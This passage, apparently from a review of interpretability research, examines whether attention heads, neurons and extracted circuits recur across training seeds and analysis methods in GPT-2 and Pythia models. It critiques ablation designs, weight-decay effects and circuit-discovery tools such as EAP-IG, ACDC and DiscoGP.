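Measurement noise may also hide a real relationship. Random errors in either score tend to pull a correlation towards zero, so the true correlations could be stronger than the small ones Bali and colleagues found.

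Using all the runs would settle much of this, and the researchers have published the trained weights. The network with 8 layers of 8 heads would need 3,200 ablations on 100 short prompts, which takes little compute compared with training 50 networks. We would calculate the correlation for each layer in each run, then average over runs. The intervals in the last column are slightly too narrow because the stability scores of any two runs partly depend on the same comparison between them. We could correct for that by resampling whole runs. The same ablations would also show whether a head and its best match are equally important in their own runs.

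Xu shows how misleading a single random draw can be. As a control for an experiment on Pythia 1B, Xu zeroed a randomly chosen set of heads, and the model's score on a test of induction rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Alone, this result would have looked like a large effect, but eight other random sets gave an average of 8.02%, with scores from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, another language model, the eight new sets all scored between 0.75% and 1.95%. Xu varied the choice of heads within a trained network, not the seed of the training run.

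### Could recurring heads produce the same correlation?

With more anchors, we could tell whether the correlation between stability and importance is negative, but not why. In the example of idle and specialised heads, the idle heads have higher stability than the specialised ones, and zeroing one does less damage. The correlation within the layer is therefore strongly negative, even though both specialised heads recur in every run.

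Redundancy could have the same effect. If every run has two heads in a layer that do the same job, each is easy to match with a head in another run, but zeroing one may do little damage. A head that does its job alone has fewer possible matches, and removing it does more damage. Self-repair by later layers can distort the comparison further.

Zero ablation sometimes has the opposite effect. If an idle head adds the same vector on every input, zeroing it can greatly reduce the model's performance, so a stable head would get a high importance score.

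To separate these explanations, we could correlate importance with the difference between a head's best match in other runs and its best match among its neighbours. We could also zero groups of similar heads together. If the important heads still matched worse than others, that would be good evidence that training distributes important work differently from run to run. This is somewhat plausible because the feature that a run relied on most could differ between seeds in Chughtai and colleagues' networks, but nobody has shown that attention heads in the deeper layers of language models work this way.

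### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Bali and colleagues find that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads, across architectures and with both optimisers. They suggest that the training objective and common pathway through the layers, which runs share, may push the stream towards similar representations even when the heads differ. This is plausible, because two runs of the linear networks discussed earlier had identical spaces of activations although none of their units matched.

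But CKA scores for the residual stream and cosines for the heads aren't on the same scale, and even unrelated activations may get a very high CKA here. The researchers use a version of CKA that computes the similarity of two inputs from the distance between their activation vectors. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets of 100 vectors would produce nearly the same table of similarities and a CKA of about 0.9. With 4,000 vectors in each set, the CKA would be below 0.2.

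It therefore matters whether the comparison used one vector per prompt, which gives 100 vectors, or one per token, which gives thousands. The paper doesn't specify which. Real activations also vary mostly along a few directions, which should lower the chance level for small sets. A simple control would be to shuffle the prompts in one run before comparing it with the other. Any similarity that remained couldn't come from the two runs responding similarly to the same inputs.

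### What weight decay changes

Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads clearly more stable in networks with 8 or 12 layers, and in all the networks without feed-forward layers. The gains were small in networks with 2 or 4 layers and feed-forward layers. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles typically stayed almost the same. The gap between the most and least stable layers narrowed, but the least stable layer stayed at about the same depth.

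Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights ($W_Q$, which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable. In the eight configurations with two layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability was −1 seven times and +1 once. These values don't measure the strength of the relationship, because two points always lie on a straight line.

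The other 18 configurations are more informative. Their correlations were all negative, between −0.03 and −0.96, although only four were statistically significant on their own. If the configurations were independent, all 18 would be unlikely to agree in sign by chance. But stability dips in the middle of most of the deeper networks, so any other property that peaks there would also correlate negatively with stability, even if it didn't affect it. Bali and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, and they examined several other properties of the heads before settling on this one.

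Large query weights could lower the stability score in a simple way, by making attention sharper. Take a token that can attend to 20 tokens, and two unrelated heads that each prefer a different one. Before the softmax, each head gives its favourite a score $g$ higher than the rest. The cosine between the two rows of attention weights is

$$\frac{2e^{g}+18}{e^{2g}+19}.$$

For $g=4$, each head puts 74% of its attention on its top token, and the cosine similarity between the two heads' patterns is 0.04. If we halve the query weights, $g$ falls to 2, each head puts only 28% on its top token, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.45. The heads still attend most to different tokens, but their patterns are much more similar because both spread their attention more evenly.

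Weight decay could therefore raise the stability score without making the heads' roles any more similar. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, but the size of the outputs doesn't show how sharp the heads' attention is. One useful test would be to measure whether AdamW also makes heads within a single run more alike. If it increases that similarity about as much as it increases stability between runs, blurring is probably the explanation.

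Weight decay could also make runs truly more similar. A network's final weights combine its starting weights with all the updates made during training, and weight decay shrinks the contribution of the starting weights a little at every step. The smaller networks used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, so each step multiplied the existing weights by 0.99999. If every batch contained five full sequences of 1,024 tokens, training took about 390,000 steps, which would leave only about $e^{-3.9}\approx2\%$ of the starting weights in the final sum. The seed determines the starting weights, but it also influences the updates, and weight decay doesn't undo that influence.

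According to the published settings for GPT-2 small, the learning rate also differed, at 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so the higher stability could come from the learning rate instead of weight decay. The smaller networks are better evidence because they had the same learning rate with both optimisers. The experiments also used only one strength of weight decay. The case for a causal effect would be stronger if stability rose steadily as the decay increased.

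Developers generally train large language models with some form of weight decay, so the AdamW results are more relevant to those models than the drop to 0.70, which comes from a network trained with Adam. If the improvement is real, a head found in a model trained with weight decay is more likely to have a similar counterpart after retraining than the Adam results suggest. The chance would still be lower in the middle layers, and the largest networks in the study have only 124 million weights.

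Weight decay could also create a link between instability and importance. It pulls all weights towards zero, and training counteracts this only where the weights help to reduce the loss. The query weights of a head that does little may therefore shrink until the head attends almost equally to every available token. Its attention would then look the same in every run, giving it a stability score near 1. An important head would keep its sharp attention, which is harder to match across runs. Training with AdamW, which applies weight decay, could therefore raise the average stability of a layer while leaving its most important heads with the lowest scores.

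## Are neurons that recur across seeds more important?

Published evidence suggests that neurons with close matches in other runs matter more than the rest, which is the opposite of the pattern for attention heads. However, only one study covered here tests this by removing neurons, and its basis for comparison is unclear. The results for heads and neurons could also both be true, because the two studies measured stability and importance differently.

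### Which neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 small networks with one another, then did the same for five networks of the larger GPT-2 medium. They called a neuron "universal", meaning that it recurs across runs, if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is the neuron's correlation with its best match in other runs minus its correlation with the best match among random mixtures of neurons. In one GPT-2 medium network, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

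They suggest that larger models may have fewer recurring neurons. Size can't explain the whole difference, though, because Pythia-160m and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers and neurons.

Many of the recurring neurons have simple descriptions. The most common kind fires on one word or piece of a word and is found mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires on the letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

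Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower it. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern was very consistent across the five seeds of GPT-2 medium, even though few individual neurons had a close match in the other seeds.

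Two rarer types of neuron affect the output less directly. Entropy neurons make the network's prediction more or less confident while barely changing which tokens it favours. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues later found that these neurons write to directions that have no direct effect on the output. This increases the magnitude of the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it. Attention deactivation neurons make a head attend to the marker at the start of the text. A typical head copies very little from that marker, so attending to it effectively switches the head off.

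The neurons may recur because most of these jobs involve particular input or output tokens, which are the same in every run. A neuron in the middle of the network that combines the results of earlier layers has no such fixed reference point. This would also fit the attention heads, which match best in the first layer and worst in the middle.

### Do large weights mean that a neuron matters?

Gurnee and colleagues infer that the recurring neurons are important from the size of their weights, which are larger than those of most neurons in the same layer. The networks were trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so training should produce them only if they reduce the loss. The researchers didn't ablate the recurring neurons as a group.

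We can make this argument precise for the simplest form of weight decay, which adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss $L$, where $w$ contains all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If training has settled, multiplying these weights by a number $s$ close to 1 can't improve the total, so

$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}L(sw)\right|_{s=1}=-2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Shrinking the neuron's weights by 1% therefore raises the loss by about $0.02\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. A neuron with larger weights is more important in this sense. The equation is only a rough guide for optimisers like Adam, which rescale each weight's steps.

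Removing the neuron is a much larger change, and its effect also depends on whether other neurons do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues found many recurring neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that fire on the marker at the start of the text. They also found that most of the neurons with the largest weights were of this kind and seemed uninteresting. Large weights are therefore some evidence of importance, but they can't replace ablation.

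### Removing the recurring neurons

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran the ablations in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, using five public GPT-2 small networks. These are apparently the same five that Gurnee and colleagues studied, so the study is more an extension of the earlier one than an independent replication. GPT-2 small is also the architecture with the unusually high share of recurring neurons.

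They saved activations on 5 million tokens when training was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. They then matched one reference network with each of the other four separately. A neuron therefore counted as recurring if its excess correlation with a single other run was above 0.5, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all four. This difference in method may have only a modest effect, since in GPT-2 medium the highest and lowest of a recurring neuron's best-match correlations with the four other runs differed by only 0.105 on average.

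The smaller sample of text matters more for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 50 times in 5 million tokens and about 1,000 times in the 100 million that Gurnee and colleagues used.

The share of recurring neurons rose during training, whichever threshold Nandan and colleagues used:

| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
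|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

In Nandan and colleagues' study, the share of recurring neurons had already reached most of its final value at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. They conclude that these neurons emerge early, but without earlier checkpoints the study can't show when they appeared.

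Over 80% of the neurons that recurred across seeds at one checkpoint still recurred at a later one. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers before the middle of the network. Some of the losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as recurring.

Nandan and colleagues then set the recurring neurons' activations to zero. This changed the network's predictions substantially, as measured by both loss and KL divergence, while zeroing non-recurring neurons changed them very little. The result held at all three checkpoints and all three thresholds. When they zeroed neurons one layer at a time, zeroing the recurring ones again did more damage, by far the most in the first layer.

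### How many neurons were in the control group?

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. At the last checkpoint, about 2,100 of them recurred and about 34,800 did not. Nandan and colleagues write that they ablated "all non-universal neurons". Taken literally, this means they removed 94% of the network's neurons with minimal effect.

That is very hard to believe. Feed-forward layers contain two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers, and this ablation would disable about 63% of those weights. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a study of a larger GPT-2 model, notes that the first feed-forward layer is generally important for the model to function. A few recurring neurons could conceivably account for nearly all of that layer's effect, but it is much less plausible that they do so in all 12 layers.

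Nandan and colleagues also call the group "control (non-universal) neurons", which could mean a smaller sample. A random sample as large as the recurring group would be a natural choice, but they don't state how many neurons they zeroed.

If that is what they used, the result means that a recurring neuron matters more on average than a non-recurring one. It wouldn't mean that the recurring neurons together matter more than all the others, since there are about 16.5 times as many non-recurring neurons as there are in such a sample. If the effects of removing neurons simply added up, removing the recurring group would have to do more than about 16.5 times as much damage as removing the sample to exceed the damage from removing all the others.

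The controls would also have to match the recurring neurons by layer. If recurring neurons are more common in the first layer and the controls come from the whole network, the comparison partly measures the importance of the first layer. The layer-by-layer ablations avoid this problem, but the number of controls in each layer is unclear too. These ablations support the conclusion if each layer had at least as many controls as recurring neurons.

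It is plausible that recurring neurons are more important, since Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons within layers and found that the recurring ones had larger weights. But we can't say how much more important they are without knowing the size of the control group.

### Why heads and neurons could give opposite results

Bali and colleagues found that the less stable heads in a layer tended to be more important, at least in deeper layers. One possible reason this differs from the result for neurons is that different kinds of component tend to score highly on the two measures of stability.

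In the previous section's example, the idle head was more stable than the specialised one on the score that Bali and colleagues used. The order reversed once we subtracted each head's best match among its own neighbours.

Excess correlation also subtracts a baseline, so it similarly gives distinctive neurons higher scores. If distinctive components tend to be important, the same network could show a negative relationship between stability and importance on the first score and a positive one on the second. This seems the simplest way to reconcile the results, and it doesn't require any real difference between heads and neurons.

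The ablations differed too. Bali and colleagues removed one head at a time, while Nandan and colleagues removed neurons in large groups. Suppose three recurring neurons do the same job, worth 6 units of performance, and any one of them can do it alone. Suppose also that three non-recurring neurons each do a separate job worth 1 unit.

| Neurons | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing all three |
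|---|---|---|
| Recurring, with the same job | 0 | 6 |
| Non-recurring, with separate jobs | 1 | 3 |

The non-recurring neurons look more important than the recurring ones when we remove neurons one at a time, but the ranking reverses when we remove them together. This is a realistic concern because Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicate neurons. However, few of these had almost identical weights, so they may only partly replace one another.

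Masking a large group of neurons can have effects that can't be predicted from masking smaller groups. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that masking part of a set of critical neurons had minimal impact, but masking the complete set made performance collapse suddenly. In models with about 70 billion weights, scores then fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks. The neurons were chosen for being critical, so masking an ordinary group of the same size might not have this effect.

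Differences between layers could also contribute. Bali and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each layer, so a very important first layer couldn't affect the result for the others. The main neuron ablation covered the whole network, so the first layer may account for much of the damage. Ranking the heads of all layers together might also make stable heads look more important. Layer differences can't be the full explanation, since Nandan and colleagues found that ablating recurring neurons also did more damage within layers.

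Zero ablation might seem to exaggerate the importance of recurring neurons, because it penalises any component with a high average output. For most recurring neurons, this is unlikely. Suppose a neuron outputs $A$ on a fraction $f$ of tokens and zero on the rest. By the formulas in the section on ablation, zeroing it does damage of

$$\mu^2+\sigma^2=fA^2,\qquad\text{of which the average contributes}\qquad \mu^2=f^2A^2.$$

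The average therefore accounts for a fraction $f$ of the damage, which is 1% for a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred and 50% for one that fires on every second token. Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons usually fire less often than others in their layer, and that neurons with very high firing rates mostly don't recur. So zeroing should exaggerate the importance of non-recurring neurons more than that of recurring ones.

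The neurons that fire on the marker at the start of the text could be an exception. They fire rarely, but many heads switch off by attending to that marker. Removing all of these neurons together may change the vector at the marker so much that heads can no longer switch off this way, which would disturb the predictions for every later token. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for part of the damage that Nandan and colleagues found.

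### How to tell these explanations apart

Researchers could test each explanation with just the five public networks by ablating both their heads and their neurons. The control neurons should come from the same layer as the recurring neurons, in equal numbers, and have similar firing rates.

| Possible explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The scores favour different kinds of component | Subtract a baseline from the heads' scores | More stable heads become the more important ones |
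| Recurring neurons duplicate one another | Remove neurons singly, then in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 | Recurring neurons do more damage only in groups |
| The first layer dominates | Leave the first layer intact | The gap between recurring neurons and controls mostly disappears |
| Zeroing penalises high average activity | Replace activations with their averages | The gap shrinks |
| Neurons that fire on the opening marker do most of the damage | Leave those neurons intact | The gap shrinks |

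Removing every neuron in all five networks, one at a time, takes 184,320 ablations. Running each ablation on 10,000 tokens takes roughly $5\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations in total, or about an hour and a quarter on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ per second. Many neurons would hardly fire in 10,000 tokens. The researchers could instead test each neuron on passages where it fires, and multiply the damage by how often such passages occur.

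If important heads still matched poorly after all these changes, while important neurons still matched well, the difference between them would be real. One possible reason is that a layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 12 heads. A neuron can specialise in a single word that every run has to handle, but a head probably has to combine several functions, and different runs may combine them differently.

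### Features instead of neurons

Most neurons don't recur, and Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might be a better unit. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Michael Lan and colleagues (2025), who found significant alignment between the dictionary features of different language models. But alignment doesn't show whether recurring features affect the output more than others do.

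McCann came close to addressing this question by matching features between separately trained Pythia runs and adding steering vectors from one run to others, but didn't compare the effects of well-matched and poorly matched features. Li did compare the effects of removing matched features, but the dictionaries in that study all came from the same network.

A direct test would remove features one at a time in one run and compare the increase in loss with how closely each feature matches a feature in other runs. It would have to account for how often each feature fires. Suppose feature F fires on one token in 100, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.1. Feature G fires on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 1. Averaged over all tokens, removing F raises the loss by 0.001 and removing G raises it by 0.0001, so F has ten times the average effect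 even though G has ten times the effect on the tokens where it fires.

F also appears a hundred times as often in the dictionary's training data, so another run is probably more likely to learn it again. Frequent features could therefore look both more stable and more important, even if stability had no other connection with importance. To avoid this, researchers could compare only features that fire about equally often. They would also need several dictionaries for each network, because another run's dictionary can lack a feature that the network has.

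## How much of the variation comes from the method that finds the circuit?

Two dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different features, and two searches of the same network can likewise find different circuits. So if a researcher finds one circuit in training run A and another in run B, the difference may come from the networks or from the search method. The result can depend on the sample of prompts, their wording, the method that scores the connections, and the cutoff for keeping a connection. Some methods also start from random numbers, so the result can depend on their seed too. Researchers can measure these effects by varying each factor on a single trained network.

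### How EAP-IG picks connections

Much of the evidence concerns EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one takes input from the earlier one's output to the residual stream. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

The method needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. In the Greater-Than task, the clean prompt might be "The war lasted from 1741 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt has a different year. To measure an edge's importance exactly, we would run the clean prompt, replace only the value passing along that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the task score $M$ changes. This takes two runs of the network per edge and prompt, so 1,000 prompts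 would take about 65 million runs.

EAP-IG estimates the same quantity for all edges at once from gradients, the rates at which $M$ changes with each edge's activation $a_e$. For a clean input $x$ and a corrupted input $x'$, the score is

$$S_e=\bigl(a_e(x')-a_e(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}\right|_{x+\frac km(x'-x)}.$$

The first factor is the change in the activation between the two prompts, and the second is the average gradient at $m$ points along the way. The researcher averages each edge's scores over all prompt pairs. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores, except any that are left unconnected.

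### 330 circuits from one network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) extracted 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task from GPT-2 small. They varied several choices at once, including how they resampled the prompts, combined the scores, intervened on the activations and pruned the graph. Together, the circuits contained only 464 distinct edges, of which 231 appeared in at least 10% of circuits and 94 in at least 30%. According to their plot's caption, 7 edges appeared in over 80% of circuits, but their list of frequencies has only 4 above 80% and 7 above 70%.

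All the circuits came from the same network, so none of this variation comes from the training seed. The published frequencies imply that the average circuit had between about 55 and 115 edges, and that two circuits typically shared roughly a quarter of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. A researcher who analysed two training runs with different settings and saw the same overlap could easily blame the seed.

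The circuits differ in which edges they include, but they all draw from the same small pool, so the choice of edges is still far from random. If we drew 330 circuits of 60 edges each at random, they would use about 15,000 different edges, over 30 times as many as these circuits did.

### Why a new sample of prompts changes the circuit

An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when we measure it exactly. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when the scores came from EAP, a simpler version of EAP-IG that uses the gradient at only one point.

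Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but small remaining errors can still change which edges make the cutoff. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the circuit can include only one of them. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.1, and the weaker edge is selected about 36% of the time if the errors are independent. With 10,000 prompts, it is selected about 0.02% of the time.

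Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to create 100 datasets, each drawn from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated the whole analysis on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 over eight combinations of model and task.

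Overlap varied widely around this average. It was 0.33 for one version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on the Greater-Than task. It was 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing the verb form that fits the noun, but that circuit apparently consisted of a single edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the other seven combinations exceeded 0.69.

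Overlap rose to about 0.79 when they generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, and to about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to such shifts than to sampling noise. This is strange, because newly generated datasets contain sampling noise too. The bootstrap circuits were also worse. In Llama-3.2-1B, when the task was to complete a sentence beginning "Mary and John went to the store" with the right name, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two conditions probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the size of the datasets.

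Some of the noise comes from EAP-IG's approximation. Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts and then stays at 1. The gradient is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second. The activation changed only while the gradient was 1, so the edge's contribution is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step and gets 1.

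CEAP was tested on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, with circuits extracted from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. Its circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and sometimes more, while being similarly faithful to the full model. Better estimates and more prompts can therefore remove part of the variation.

### Different wording, different circuit

Using more prompts doesn't help if the network uses different edges for different wordings. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written from several templates, and extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, so noise in the individual circuits can't explain the split.

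An edge's average score over both groups then depends on the share of prompts from each. Suppose edge P scores 1 on the first group and 0 on the second, edge Q does the reverse, and the cutoff is 0.5. If 60% of the prompts belong to the first group, P averages 0.6 and only P enters the circuit. If 40% do, only Q enters. Two studies of subject–verb agreement in the same network could therefore report circuits with no edges in common because they used different mixes of prompts.

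The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts doesn't contradict this, since they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. They also found their circuits by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between templates as long as the mix of templates stays the same.

### Changing the method can matter more than changing the task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP) on six tasks and five models. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and feed-forward layers had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

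The circuit for a whole task consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, or 0.16 when the components were individual neurons. Two random circuits, each containing a tenth of the components, would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, which is more than the two methods' circuits overlapped for the same task.

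High overlap between circuits can be misleading. On a typical model and task, 88.6% of the components that EAP-IG picked for a single example belonged to the task's circuit, which looks very stable. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of what these circuits share is whole feed-forward layers, which every run has in the same places. Two training runs could therefore show high overlap without sharing anything specific to the task. A fair test would also compare circuits for different tasks, to check whether the overlap between runs on the same task is any higher.

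Settings that seem minor can also change the circuit greatly. ACDC, an older method, removes each edge in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Within a layer, it visits the heads in numerical order. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled that order while analysing GPT-2. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. This is a particular problem for comparing training runs because the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so ACDC could find different circuits in two networks that differ only in the order of their heads.

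### Two accurate circuits with almost no edges in common

The instability of circuits is more troubling because different circuits can each match the full model fairly well. Méloux and colleagues used two variants of EAP-IG to find circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. The circuits had 20 and 5 edges and shared only one, yet each disagreed with the full model on only about a tenth of the prompts.

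Chen and colleagues searched for such pairs deliberately. They used DiscoGP, which starts from random values and learns an on–off switch for every edge, aiming for a small set of edges that can do the task with all the others set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. For the name task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but it is about twice the overlap expected between two random circuits of these sizes (about 46 edges, or 1.9%), even though the second search penalised overlap.

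The tool's own seed has a large effect even without the penalty. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches that differed only in their random starting values. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. Requiring all 20 searches to agree is a severe test, because an edge that each search had an independent 80% chance of finding would appear in all 20 only 1.2% of the time. The average overlap between two searches would be easier to compare with the other results.

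Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct circuits support the task independently and are all active when the network runs normally. One reason to doubt this is that their accuracy test is easy to pass, since a circuit only has to make the right name more probable than the other name. When they used another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between circuits from different seeds was 0.064 if the circuits only had to get the answer right. It rose to 0.340 if they had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lenient test therefore explains some of the difference between circuits.

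The other concerns removing the first circuit from the full network. This leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. Either way, the second circuit doesn't keep the network performing the task once the first is removed.

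A further experiment suggests that the circuits share a small core. Three edges alone reached 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one late attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task. It did find good circuits when they split the prompts into two templates by the order of the names and searched each separately. Here too, the circuit depended on which prompts they counted as one task.

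### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that they need not. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They gave five Pythia models lists of unrelated words that ended by repeating the first few words, and each model had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC three times with new words, which gave 75 circuits.

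The models may not use different machinery for rare and common words, even though the extracted circuits differed between frequency bands and, in the four larger models, were consistently larger for rarer words. Only 1% to 2% of the edges that appeared in a single condition were stable when the researchers repeated the extraction. They also added each band's own edges to the core found in all five conditions and tested the result on every band. Depending on the model, the edges helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. If the edges did something specific to rare words, they should have helped much less on common ones.

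To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and in those models the tests found differences in both the circuits and what they did.

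ACDC seems to return one of many possible parts of a single computation. The pairs of circuits that Chen and colleagues made to differ might also be parts of one computation, but neither paper tests whether those pairs share a mechanism. Within one network, a researcher can add the edges of one circuit to another and see what changes. This experiment is harder between training runs because the edges of run A have no meaning in run B until we have matched the components of the two networks.

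### A guarantee against small changes to the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the unstable parts of a circuit. They run a method such as EAP-IG 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the dataset in which each prompt or image has a fixed probability of being deleted. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in nearly all of the 1,000 circuits, and as outside it if it appears in almost none. The procedure makes no decision about the other components and leaves them out of the circuit.

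The guarantee follows from how often a changed example gets deleted. Suppose the deletion probability is 0.6 and a component appears in more than 95% of the circuits. If we now replace one example, 60% of the analyses delete it and give the same result as before. The other 40% could all change, but the component would still appear in more than 55% of the circuits. With $r$ changed examples, a deletion probability $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, the component keeps its majority as long as

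$$\tau-(1-p^{\,r})\ge\tfrac12,$$

which here allows for only one change. By this reasoning, the component could still drop below 95% and lose its certificate, although Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged. The largest number of changes they report covering is 59. For that, each analysis has to delete nearly 99% of the examples, so the dataset must be large.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits needed 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits to reach 100% accuracy. This suggests that many of the edges that appear in some analyses but not others aren't needed to get the answer right.

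Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits agree across random seeds, and take this as evidence that their procedure is reliable. These seeds vary the procedure, not the trained model, so a circuit could pass every such check and still be missing from a network trained from another seed. Certification would still help with comparisons between training runs, because it removes edges that would have differed even if the model had stayed the same.

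### Tools retrained on one network

Feature dictionaries are themselves trained, so they can vary a lot between seeds. As described earlier, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same layer of one Pythia network shared only 42% of their features.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces $UV^\top$, each reading from one direction, $V$, and writing to another, $U$. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same four-layer language model twice, using different seeds. The average best-match cosine between the two decompositions was only 0.48 for the $U$ directions and 0.51 for the $V$ directions.

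Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version separates out only the pieces that matter on chosen inputs and leaves the rest of the model undivided. They applied it to the same model with just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and again used two seeds. This time the decompositions agreed strongly, especially on the $V$ directions. The $U$ directions agreed somewhat less in the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend. They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

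The published comparison used two memorised completions, which are an easy case, and it doesn't show whether the agreement would hold for a broader set of inputs. It does show that the same tool can be far more repeatable on one question than on another, so a baseline measured for one task or dictionary can't be reused for a different one.

### Measure the overlap within one run first

Suppose we analyse run A twice, with new prompts and a new tool seed each time, and the two circuits have an overlap of 0.6. If run B contained exactly the same circuit, we would expect an overlap of about 0.6 between the runs too, because the method's results vary that much even when the run is the same. An overlap of 0.55 between A and B would therefore be weak evidence that the training seed changed the circuit, but an overlap of 0.1 would be strong evidence that the runs differ, provided that repeated analyses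 of B also produce similar circuits.

The results from Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much this changes the interpretation of real data, although they compared word frequencies instead of training seeds:

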